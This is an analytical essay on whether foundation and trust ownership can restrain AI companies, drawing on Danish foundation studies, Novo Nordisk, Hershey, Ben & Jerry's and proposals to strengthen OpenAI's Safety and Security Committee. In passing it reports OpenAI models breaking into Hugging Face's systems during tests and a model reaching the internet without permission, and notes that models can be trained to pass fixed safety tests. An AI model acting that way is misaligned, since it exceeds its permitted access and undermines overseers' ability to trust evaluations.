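Steen Thomsen co-wrote nearly all of these studies, and enterprise foundations, including the Carlsberg Foundation, helped fund the 2025 study. These ties are a reason for independent replication, particularly of the large difference in market value. Several datasets, along with German and Swedish studies by other researchers, support the more modest conclusion that these companies are not noticeably worse run than others.

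### Distance between foundation and company

Danish foundations differ greatly in how closely they are tied to their companies. Some have the same directors as the company and no office of their own, while others have a separate board, staff and building. Hansmann and Thomsen used these differences to study 110 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. They gave each company a point for every feature that separated it from its foundation or encouraged the foundation's directors to think like owners. The table applies their index to OpenAI.

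| Feature that earns a point | OpenAI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No more than two of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board | No, nine do |
| Outsiders own part of the company, but its shares do not trade publicly | Yes |
| Outsiders' shares trade on a stock exchange | No |
| The foundation owns more than one company | No |
| The foundation and the company have different addresses | Unclear |
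| The foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose | Arguable, because its purpose concerns AGI |

The highest possible score is five because a company's shares cannot be both listed and unlisted. One extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a substantial difference given that the average return was 5%.

Companies did best when some of the foundation's board, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. On a typical foundation board of six, that means one director. Companies with no shared directors did worse than average. Overall, companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, against 3.8% for those that shared more. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep a foundation informed without leaving its board to supervise itself.

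The study cannot prove that distance caused the higher profits, because successful companies can more easily afford separate offices and outside directors. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, the effect disappeared, but the scores changed so little in five years that this test was unlikely to detect one. They also calculated scores for 1998 and found that companies with more distance that year tended to earn more a decade later, while high profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores. This makes it less likely that profits produced the distance, but a third factor, such as a careful founder, could have produced both.

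A larger problem for an AI company is that the index measures how well a foundation pursues profit. A typical Danish charter, such as that of the paint maker Hempel's foundation, requires the foundation to put the company's continuation and development first and give to charity from what is left. Directors who keep their distance from managers can judge them more objectively, but still by the charter's aims. Replacing most of the OpenAI Foundation's shared directors might therefore make it a more demanding owner without making it more cautious. The result would depend on whether the new directors cared more about the mission's safety aims or about the money for grants.

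Hansmann and Thomsen expected charitable aims to increase the pressure for profit, because directors who want to give money away need the company to earn it. They could not isolate this effect in their data. Schröder and Thomsen found, consistent with that expectation, that companies owned by charitable foundations had higher profit margins than companies whose foundations also supported the founder's family. This finding fits the concern that the OpenAI Foundation's plans for medical research could make it reluctant to delay a product.

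The two studies conflict on whether a stock-market listing helps. In the Danish sample, listed companies were more profitable. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed companies in their sample earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than similar unlisted ones and invested less, which they attribute to pressure from outside shareholders. The Danish result may arise partly because profitable companies find it easier to list. If outside shareholders shorten a company's time horizon even when they cannot outvote the foundation, OpenAI's possible listing could change its behaviour without changing any of the Foundation's rights.

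### Do they give up profit for other people?

Foundation-owned companies do appear to treat some people better. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, a companion study by Schröder and Thomsen, found that listed foundation-owned companies had higher ratings for environmental and social conduct than companies of similar size in the same industries. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, an article by a co-author of the research, puts the difference at about eight points. An earlier version of the research found that foundation-owned companies had an advantage only over family firms, though they did no worse than investor-owned companies.

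Ratings of this kind depend heavily on a company's policies and reports. A company can raise its score by publishing emissions targets, which costs little compared with cancelling a profitable product. The foundation-owned companies also earned at least as much as their competitors, so the averages show no sign that good conduct cost them much. But averages might not reveal a few expensive decisions, or companies that would otherwise have earned even more.

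The evidence on jobs comes closer to showing a real sacrifice. Foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs than others in the 2008 financial crisis, although Schröder and Thomsen describe this estimate as not highly significant. Draheim and Franke (2017) found in *Foundation owned firms* that such companies in Germany employ more people relative to their other resources than matching companies do. A foundation may be sparing workers at the expense of profit, or it may be keeping skilled staff it will need when sales recover, but in either case the people who benefit work for the company.

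Customers may benefit too. An old argument for nonprofits is that they have less reason to exploit buyers who cannot judge quality, such as patients choosing a treatment. Schröder and Thomsen found that the financial advantage of foundation ownership was larger in health care, medical equipment and drugs. This fits the argument if buyers reward trustworthy sellers. Businesses also struggle to judge the safety of the AI models they buy, so a trusted owner might help OpenAI sell to them. But the incentive to earn customers' trust does little for people who never deal with the company.

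### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

In November 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace Novo Nordisk's chair and most of its board. Parameter's *Novo Nordisk board resigns in power struggle with top shareholder* reports that the foundation holds over 25% of the shares but more than 70% of the votes, so the other shareholders combined could not outvote it.

Novo Nordisk became Europe's most valuable company in 2024 through the success of its weight-loss drug, Wegovy. It then lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares fell by more than 40% in 2025. That May, the company dismissed its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, over the lost lead (Jacobsen, 2025, *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members to step*). Mike Doustdar replaced him in August and began a large restructuring that included about 9,000 job cuts.

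The foundation and the board agreed that the board needed new members but disagreed on how many. According to *Leadership shakeup hits Novo Nordisk amid foundation dispute* (B2B News, 2025), Helge Lund, the chair, said that the board wanted to add selected skills while "maintaining continuity", whereas the foundation "wanted a more extensive reconfiguration". The foundation also accused the directors of being too slow to recognise changes in the market. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) also describes a dispute about speed.

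On October 21 Lund and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation had the votes to elect whomever it liked without their agreement. On November 14 the shareholders' meeting elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* reports that the four directors elected by employees kept their seats, as did Kasim Kutay, who heads the foundation's investment company.

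Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive and had chaired the foundation since 2018. He expected to chair the company for two or three years. The Novo Nordisk Foundation announced that he was keeping his post there but giving up the chair of its investment company. He now chairs both the company and the foundation that is supposed to supervise it, much as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI. He would count as only one shared director in Hansmann and Thomsen's index, but a shared chair probably reduces the distance between foundation and company far more than an ordinary shared director does.

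The foundation met all four requirements for a check. It had the votes, and its chair knew the business well enough to judge the managers' plans for himself. It had a strong motive because its wealth was falling with the share price. Its decision also lasted. The new directors took their seats and backed Doustdar's restructuring, as BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* had predicted.

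This is far more than OpenAI's board achieved in 2023, but the foundation had an easier task. It left the chief executive in place, and he wanted the same plan. The other investors had lost a great deal of money and had good reason to want a recovery. Nobody with the power to damage the company, such as a supplier or its researchers, stood to lose from the decision. The foundation used its control to make Novo Nordisk compete harder, which most ordinary shareholders would have wanted too.

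The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter has four objectives, according to Fried and Reiter. One is to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk and related companies. The others are to support medical research, diabetes care at Danish research hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, and all three depend on a steady flow of money from the company. Danish law also makes directors liable for losses they cause the company intentionally or through negligence. A Novo Nordisk director who gave up large profits to help strangers would have less legal protection than an OpenAI director who gave up large profits for safety reasons.

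### Hershey's trust tries to sell

In July 2002, the trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust announced that they planned to sell their controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The trust supports a school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, the town that the company's founder built around his factory. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey shares, and the trustees planned to spread the proceeds across other investments.

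Many people in the town feared that a new owner would close the factory. Pennsylvania's attorney general, then a candidate for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. He won a preliminary injunction, which blocked the sale until the court could hear the full case, and the trustees soon abandoned the plan.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) used an event study of Hershey's share price to estimate what this cost. An event study predicts how a share would have moved with the rest of the market and treats the difference on important dates as the effect of the news. The paper reports that Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 when investors learned of the proposed sale and fell to $65.00 after it collapsed. With market movements removed, the announcement raised the price by more than 25% and the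 cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%, according to Harvard Law School's *When sweet charity became bittersweet*.

From these movements they calculated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust, which then owned 31% of the company's equity, bore about $850 million of that loss. They concluded that the attorney general had harmed the children he was supposed to protect and had kept the company under an unsuitable owner.

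Hansmann and Thomsen object that this was one event at one company. Over the four years around the proposed sale, Hershey's shares did much better than its industry and the Dow Jones index, and they had beaten both consistently over at least 35 years. The two findings are compatible, because a company can perform well under a trust and still be worth more to a buyer who would run it differently or pay extra just to control it.

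The share price also doesn't account for harm to the town. If a buyer could save $100 million a year by moving production elsewhere, the price would rise because of the saving, even if workers lost wages and shops stood empty. Klick and Sitkoff argue that blocking the sale made society worse off. The share price alone doesn't show this, because part of the shareholders' $2.7 billion might have come at the town's expense. Nobody knows how large that part would have been, since the sale never happened.

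The attorney general, not the trust, protected outsiders at great expense to investors. The trustees had chosen to take the money, and they could defend that choice because their duty was to the school. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* also points out that Milton Hershey himself had considered selling the company more than once. The trustees had the legal power to sell and a clear motive, but opposition from the town and the state stopped the sale.

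The attorney general argued in court that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable regards this as a distortion of trust law, because the founder had set up the trust for the school's pupils. The argument would fit the OpenAI Foundation better, because its stated beneficiary is all of humanity. If its directors tried to sell control of OpenAI, an attorney general could object on behalf of the public, and no narrower purpose would stand in the way. But an attorney general who can block a sale to save local jobs could also press a foundation to keep a company growing to protect those jobs.

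### Looking for a counterexample

A true counterexample would be a foundation that knowingly gave up large profits, over the objections of outside investors, to protect people with no connection to the company. Fried and Reiter know of no older foundation-owned company where the mission conflicts so sharply with investors' interests. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only company they put in this group is Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors of the company, rather than a foundation, guarded the mission.

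The Robert Bosch Foundation owns about 94% of Bosch, the German engineering company, but has no control over it. A separate industrial trust has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the rest. The people who decide whether to delay a product therefore do not manage the charity that would lose money from the delay. Anthropic's trust also separates control from the right to profits, but Bosch's profits go mostly to a charity instead of to investors, so no shareholder can threaten to withhold funds.

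Even this arrangement did not prevent serious misconduct. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise staff properly, after it supplied engine software that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests. The pollution harmed people who breathed it, few of whom had any dealings with Bosch. The trust had power over the company but may not have known what the engineers were doing.

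The foundation that owns Carl Zeiss, the German optics company, has a more visible social purpose. It uses the money from its stake to meet the company's capital needs, share surpluses with employees, and support research and community projects. The founder's rules permanently commit the company to this generosity. But the foundation gives away profits after the company has earned them, and it has not had to choose between a profitable product and the public's safety.

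The Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882, has an unusual defence against gradual changes in its values. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its whole board, so the directors cannot choose successors who are slightly more comfortable with the company's plans. However, scientists also have reason to want high profits from the brewery, because roughly half of the money that Danish enterprise foundations give away goes to basic research.

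The Mozilla Foundation is the nearest thing to a counterexample. Its company gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser. Yet since 2019 Firefox has by default blocked many of the trackers that advertisers use to follow people across websites, which works against the advertising business that pays for the browser. Mozilla's mission probably influenced that choice. The cost to Mozilla is hard to estimate, because privacy also attracts users and Google kept paying. The decision also mainly protects Firefox's own users, and Mozilla had no outside investors to object.

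### Why AI companies are harder to restrain

Foundation-owned companies usually grow with money they have already earned. Thomsen and colleagues warn that this form of ownership suits only companies with substantial equity and enough cash flow to pay for much of their own expansion. Foundations are reluctant to issue new shares if they want to keep control, and to borrow if they want the company to survive. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that some of these companies may earn high returns because they have only enough capital for their best projects and turn down others that would be profitable.

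A brewery can stay smaller than its rivals for decades on those terms, but OpenAI and Anthropic need so much computing power that they have to keep satisfying outside investors. In the Danish study, returns were highest where the foundation owned half to three-quarters of the company's equity. OpenAI's Foundation probably owns less than a quarter, so other shareholders bear most of the cost of its caution and have more reason to resist it.

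Long-term ownership also helps less when the market moves quickly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has the patience that defenders of foundation ownership praise, and the drugs industry is slow because a new medicine takes years of trials. Even so, the foundation replaced most of the company's board within about a year and a half of the company's peak because the directors had reacted too slowly to a rival. OpenAI's and Anthropic's overseers have even less time, because their rivals may release a better model within weeks.

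Staff have less power to undo decisions at most older foundation-owned companies than at an AI company. If half the managers resign, a shipping company still has its ships, and a drug maker still has its factories and patents. An AI company also keeps its trained models when its researchers leave, but those models can soon fall behind a rival's. The researchers can take much of what they know to another company, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Danish employees also have a less destructive way to object than resigning, because the law entitles them to elect directors to the boards of both the company and the foundation. They used this right at only 21% of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied.

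Another difference is who gets hurt when something goes wrong. A bad beer or hearing aid mostly harms the buyer, who can complain, sue or choose another brand. Regulators also check medicines before they are sold, so Novo Nordisk's foundation is not the public's main protection against a dangerous drug. The OpenAI Foundation, however, may be the last body able to stop a model that could injure millions of people who never used it.

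Banks are a better comparison, because their failures can hurt depositors, borrowers and taxpayers who had no say in the risks. Denmark's foundation-owned banks have a poor record. A 1988 law allowed cooperative savings banks to become companies controlled by new foundations. Seventeen did so, and only six survived until 2009. Some collapsed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for supervising them badly.

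Hansmann and Thomsen left banks out of their main study, mainly because banks' financial accounts are hard to compare with those of other companies. They suggest that the foundations' directors felt less responsible because they were not carrying on the work of an admired founder. The law had also required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the board of the bank they were supervising. It is hard to separate these explanations with so few banks, but Danish legislators acted on the overlap between boards in 2011, when they barred a bank's directors from forming a majority on the board of the foundation that controls it. The OpenAI Foundation would break that rule if it applied to AI companies, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

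## Can guardians whom investors cannot remove do more harm than good?

Most critics of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust fear that they will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. In their account, guardians at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023 hurt or endangered investors and brought about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble". Anthropic, the third company they study, has had no such crisis.

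### Why guardians might do too much

Investors cannot replace guardians, whose legal duties usually let them put the mission ahead of profit. A guardian who makes an expensive mistake can therefore keep her seat.

Companies often deal with this problem by paying people for results. A chief executive who owns shares gains when investors do, so investors don't have to watch her every decision. Nobody can pay a guardian in the same way, because a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. A guardian who prevents a disaster by delaying a dangerous product may look no different from one who delays a harmless product.

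Fried and Reiter accept the usual worry that guardians will give in to founders, investors and employees because nothing rewards them for resisting. But nothing rewards guardians for good judgement either, so they may also pursue a personal cause, misjudge their own power, or care more about taking a stand than about succeeding. This reasoning does not show which kind of mistake is more common, so the argument depends on what guardians have actually done.

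Fried and Reiter say the arrangement may have worked as intended if guardians give up profit and advance the mission. A loss to investors is therefore not a failure by itself. The arrangement clearly fails only when the guardians harm both investors and the mission.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the company. To complete the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board.

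Unilever kept control of finances and operations, appointed the chief executive and filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could ask for a colleague's removal. The board oversaw the social mission, the company's charitable giving and the "essential integrity" of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

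For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board later said in a lawsuit that it had objected in 2008 to the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever had kept the factory open. If so, the board privately protected the town from a closure that Unilever wanted.

In July 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. The directors opposed sales in the West Bank and other areas beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Fried and Reiter say that Israeli anti-discrimination law barred Zinger from selling in Israel while refusing customers in those areas. The company's announcement said the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board publicly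 disowned it.

The directors based their decision on their responsibility for the social mission. Fried and Reiter think they exceeded that responsibility, because the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan" and the merger agreement tied it to the company's historical causes. But the agreement also let the mission evolve in ways consistent with its history, so it can be read as supporting either the directors or their critics.

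Politicians in Israel and the United States condemned the decision, and some customers boycotted the company in return. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. Several of those states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever that were together worth almost $1 billion, Gioino reports. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors, who said Unilever should have disclosed the board's plans. A federal judge dismissed the investors' suit, according to Law360's *Investor Suit Over Subsidiary’s Resolution To Boycott Israel Is Dismissed* (2023).

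In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed areas under its Hebrew and Arabic names. His licence would have expired at the end of that year, but he could now sell there for as long as he liked, partly because the board had tried to stop the sales.

The board sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers. An arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choice of recipients. That November the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and censoring the board's statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

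By then Unilever had decided to part with its ice cream brands, and in December 2025 it finished separating them into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever did this partly to escape the board. At about the same time, Ben & Jerry's bylaws gained a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January only two directors were left, both with ties to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

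The former directors challenged the changes in court, with little success so far. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company funded, a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes the judge as admitting that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension".

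Days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have worked on civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*), so they may still defend the mission.

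The old foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum calls that account a "mischaracterization". Brady (2026) also reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that the brand's sales grew by 9% over the year to September. The company evidently did not need its old guardians to sell ice cream, but sales growth is weak evidence of whether it still serves its social mission.

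### How much do two failures prove?

Crises were infrequent, even though there were two failures at three companies. Ben & Jerry's guardians had served for almost 21 years before the 2021 dispute. OpenAI's had overseen a company with investors for more than four years when they dismissed Altman, and their successors have gone three years without a similar crisis. That makes two crises in about 29 combined years, or roughly one every 14 years. Because this estimate rests on only two events, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

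Directors who answer to investors make expensive mistakes too. Unilever's shareholders elected the board that oversaw its failed bid for the consumer health business of GSK, a drug maker, and Unilever's shares fell sharply when news of the bid came out in January 2022. Fried and Reiter may be right to doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answer to investors. But to show that guardians are unusually dangerous, researchers would have to compare how often each kind of board does serious damage, and three companies are too few for that.

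The financial damage at Unilever is also hard to measure. Gioino reports that its shares fell by 8% in the week after the announcement and by more than a fifth over six months. However, three days after the announcement Unilever published disappointing results because rising commodity costs had squeezed its profits, and its shares fell by as much as 6% that day. The six months also included the GSK bid. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the weak results but, unlike Klick and Sitkoff in their work on Hershey, did not use an event study to separate the causes. The pension funds' sales probably explain little of the fall, because they came to less than 1% of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion. The dispute clearly cost Unilever money and took up years of management time, but nobody has shown that it cost billions.

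Fried was also an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes, which is a reason to treat the paper's account of contested events with caution.

The claim that the guardians defeated their own mission therefore matters more than the share price. If the board had done nothing in 2021, Zinger would probably have gone on selling under a renewed licence. The board's decision did not create those sales, but it took away later directors' chance to end them. In return, Unilever made promises worth at least $25 million to causes the board supported, though it allegedly did not keep some of them. That is a poor result, but not much worse for the directors' aims in the region than doing nothing would have been.

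Later events support Fried and Reiter more strongly. The old guardians had risked their authority over all their causes on one dispute, and by late 2026 they had lost their seats and the foundation was closing. They could no longer defend fair trade, sustainable farming or any other cause in their care.

The guardians also lost because they had too little power. The board could refuse to renew a licence, but it could not stop Unilever from transferring the rights. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "fully insulated", yet a new owner removed them by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that Unilever acted for more than four years as if it could not remove the guardians, and that the directors are still challenging the change in court. The OpenAI Foundation is better protected, because OpenAI needs its consent for bylaw changes that disproportionately harm the foundation's special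 shares. The foundation also has much wider powers, so its mistakes could do more damage.

Whether OpenAI's board did more harm than good by firing Altman in 2023 depends on what would have happened if it had left him in place. He got his job back, and safety-minded researchers such as Ilya Sutskever later left, which Fried and Reiter say may well have made OpenAI less safe. But Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and might have left anyway. Researchers who leave can also work on safety elsewhere, so their departure doesn't necessarily make the world less safe. The crisis may even have encouraged the attorneys general to defend the nonprofit's control in 2025, but nobody can show that it had either effect.

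Sutskever and Mira Murati both saw the crisis from inside, and Gioino points out that neither gave guardians power over the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Their choice is only weak evidence against guardians, because founders have other reasons to want control for themselves.

Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present guardians to repeat the events of 2023. The new directors presumably got their seats partly because people expected them to behave differently, and they know that engineers can leave. They can also direct the Foundation's growing wealth to causes they favour. Even Fried and Reiter therefore think that, for the next few years, the directors are more likely to restrain the company too little than too much. Their warning is about successors who have not been chosen yet and may act in ways nobody expects, just as nobody in 2000 foresaw what Ben & Jerry's board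 would do in 2021.

### A failsafe and its cost

Fried and Reiter propose letting shareholders remove guardians through a failsafe like Anthropic's, which they call a "kill switch". The threat of removal can restrain guardians even if shareholders never vote. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to "back off" if investors really dislike their plans, because guardians don't want to lose their positions.

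The failsafe would also give angry investors a less destructive way to overrule the guardians. OpenAI's investors had no vote in 2023, so the board's opponents used threats that could have left the company without staff within days. A vote would have taken longer, giving the directors time to explain themselves, and the company would have kept its staff. But even with a failsafe, employees could still threaten to resign if they thought a vote was too slow.

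The drawback of letting investors remove guardians is that guardians will not impose losses larger than investors will tolerate. Suppose shareholders in a $1 trillion company would accept a loss of $20 billion before going to the trouble and embarrassment of removing the guardians. The guardians could order a three-month delay that costs $10 billion, but not a year's pause that costs $100 billion, even if they thought the pause would prevent much greater harm to other people. The failsafe therefore rules out large sacrifices, even though a company is most likely to need guardians when safety is very expensive.

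Fried and Reiter reply that investors are unlikely to use a failsafe when humanity is in danger, because many would not want to and others would fear public anger or government intervention. This is convincing when everyone can see the danger, but much less so when experts disagree about whether a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. In the earlier model of a delayed release, an investor who cared only about money would launch at that level of risk, while a body that weighed all the harm equally would wait. Shareholders could sincerely believe that the guardians were being unreasonable and remove them for doing their job.

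The result also depends on who owns the shares. Requiring a high majority protects guardians if a modest group of shareholders shares their mission. Unilever was Ben & Jerry's only shareholder, so a failsafe would have let it dismiss the board whenever it liked. At Anthropic, outside investors now need the founders' support to use the failsafe, so it gives investors less protection from the guardians than Fried and Reiter assumed in May 2026.

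A company might still reasonably choose guardians with a failsafe over no guardians at all, especially if investors would refuse to fund it without a failsafe. But Fried and Reiter say a failsafe would "substantially degrade" the guardians' ability to protect society, and they warn regulators not to expect many companies to install guardians without one.

### If rivals take the business

Even wise guardians may achieve little if only one or two companies have them. Fried and Reiter argue that "unguarded" rivals will rush to take any profitable opportunity that a guarded company gives up, and that the guarded company's engineers may take abandoned projects elsewhere. They cite a change to Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic had previously paused work on a model that might be dangerous, but said it would no longer pause if a competitor released a comparable or better one.

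How much guardians reduce risk by stopping a launch depends on whether the companies' risks add up or replace each other. Suppose two companies each plan a launch with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10%, and guardians who stop one launch cut it to 5%. But suppose the danger comes from an attacker who will use whichever model is available. If guardians stop one launch, he can use the other company's model, and the risk hardly changes. The risk could rise if the rival is more careless and uses the money from its new customers to build stronger models.

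An amateur who wants to break into a water plant is a danger of this second kind. By contrast, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the danger came from OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI had been more careful, a rival would not have caused the same break-in instead. The argument from rivals is therefore a much weaker objection to restraint in testing and security than to restraint in releases. But the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has its clearest power over releases, where the argument is stronger.

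A delay can also help when a rival will eventually launch something similar. If the rival is a month behind, a three-month delay gives water companies one more month to repair their systems before either model is available. If the rival is a year behind, the companies get all three months. Guardians can therefore do the most good at a company with a long lead. Fried and Reiter say that competitors' progress has reduced the public benefit of slowing OpenAI.

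Restraint at one company might encourage restraint at others, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models. But at the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. Brady reports that Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress was too slow by January. The delay shows that a leading company can choose to wait, at least for a few weeks, while its rivals keep working, but Amodei announced it as chief executive, so it is not evidence that the trust restrained him.

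## Which changes would make the check stronger?

Most published proposals concern OpenAI, whose Foundation already has the legal power to stop a release. They would give it better information or a stronger motive to use that power, or make its decisions more likely to last. Few need a new law, but nearly all need the Foundation's directors to agree.

### A separate board

Campaigners and some of OpenAI's own advisers have asked for more distance between the Foundation and the company. Campaigners told California's attorney general in a May 2026 letter, quoted in the *OpenAI Report Card*, that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission, since disbanded, to advise on its charitable work. The commission recommended a clearer separation between the mission and the company's commercial aims, the Chronicle of Philanthropy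 reported.

A separate board would mainly strengthen the directors' motive to restrain the company, because they would not have spent the previous year approving the launch they were now asked to delay. If four of the nine shared directors left the company's board, directors who serve only the Foundation would have a majority on the Foundation's board. On the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), replacing one shared member would probably be enough.

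The Foundation would lose some knowledge of the company's plans. It could limit the loss by keeping one or two shared directors, the number that worked best in Denmark, and by sending observers to the company's board meetings. The California Attorney General's memorandum guarantees only the SSC's chair the right to observe those meetings.

The shared directors could block the change by refusing to give up their seats. They could also choose new colleagues who are independent on paper but reluctant to oppose Altman. Not For Private Gain wrote in 2025 that serving both boards might be too difficult even for conscientious directors. It added that a crucial test of their loyalty would be whether they could admit this and fix it.

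### Staff and lawyers

Since November 2025, Not For Private Gain has called for full-time staff and consulting experts for the SSC, and for a Foundation chief executive who is independent of the company and knows how to oversee AI safety. It has also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

The Foundation has relied on the company's lawyers at least once, when a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. The memorandum also makes the company's chief compliance officer partly responsible for training shared directors in their separate duties. If the SSC and the company disagreed about whether a training run needed the committee's approval, the company's lawyers could not give the committee impartial advice.

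This reform would be cheap. Fifty specialists at an average of $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 5% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. The specialists could also use the technical help that the company must already provide for free.

The directors could defeat the reform by not hiring anyone. Specialists who hoped to work for OpenAI later might also be too lenient with it. The Foundation could bar them from joining the company for two years after they leave, though that would make recruitment harder.

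### Reports that bypass managers

The SSC's staff could investigate only the problems they heard about, and there is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain how it informs the SSC of such incidents.

A protected reporting line would let employees contact the Foundation without going through a manager. California's AI safety law, SB 53, already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but the reports go to the company's officers and directors. OpenAI could send them to the SSC as well and promise in writing not to punish anyone for using the channel. This would lead to some false alarms and a greater risk of leaks.

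A hotline alone would probably not have prevented the breach because, according to OpenAI, the employees who saw the warning signs did not understand them. An automatic reporting rule would work better. The contract between the company and the Foundation could require the company to notify the SSC within a day whenever a model reaches the internet without permission, even if staff think the event is harmless. Managers could weaken the rule by defining such events narrowly, so the SSC should write the definitions.

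### Conditions and decisions that outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot tell what would convince the SSC that a delayed model is ready for release. They could check a condition such as "no release until three outside teams have each tried for 200 hours and failed to make the model break into a replica water plant".

Conditions like this one would help meet three of the four requirements. The SSC would know which results to ask for. Its members would commit before they knew how much a delay would cost. Managers and employees would find it harder to call a delay arbitrary, which would help the decision last.

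OpenAI accepts the principle but has been slow to apply it. Astra reached the "Critical" level before the Preparedness Framework included safeguards for that level, and Not For Private Gain complains that the company had to improvise. In September 2026, OpenAI called full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) an "aspirational north star".

The company could also rewrite an inconvenient condition before a launch. Not For Private Gain found that the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, leaves out several promises in the Preparedness Framework, including promises to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level and to have outsiders test the safeguards. The newer document says only that OpenAI "may" seek outsiders' input. Moving the release conditions into that document would let California enforce them, and requiring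 the SSC's written consent to any change would make them harder to loosen.

A test used as a fixed condition can turn out to measure the wrong thing, and developers can train a model to pass it. The SSC should therefore keep its current power to halt a model that meets every condition.

Publishing the SSC's decisions would help outsiders judge whether the committee uses its power to delay models. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to release the private documents that define the committee's authority and an account of when the committee has delayed models. It has also asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time of each important release decision, showing that the committee considered only the mission.

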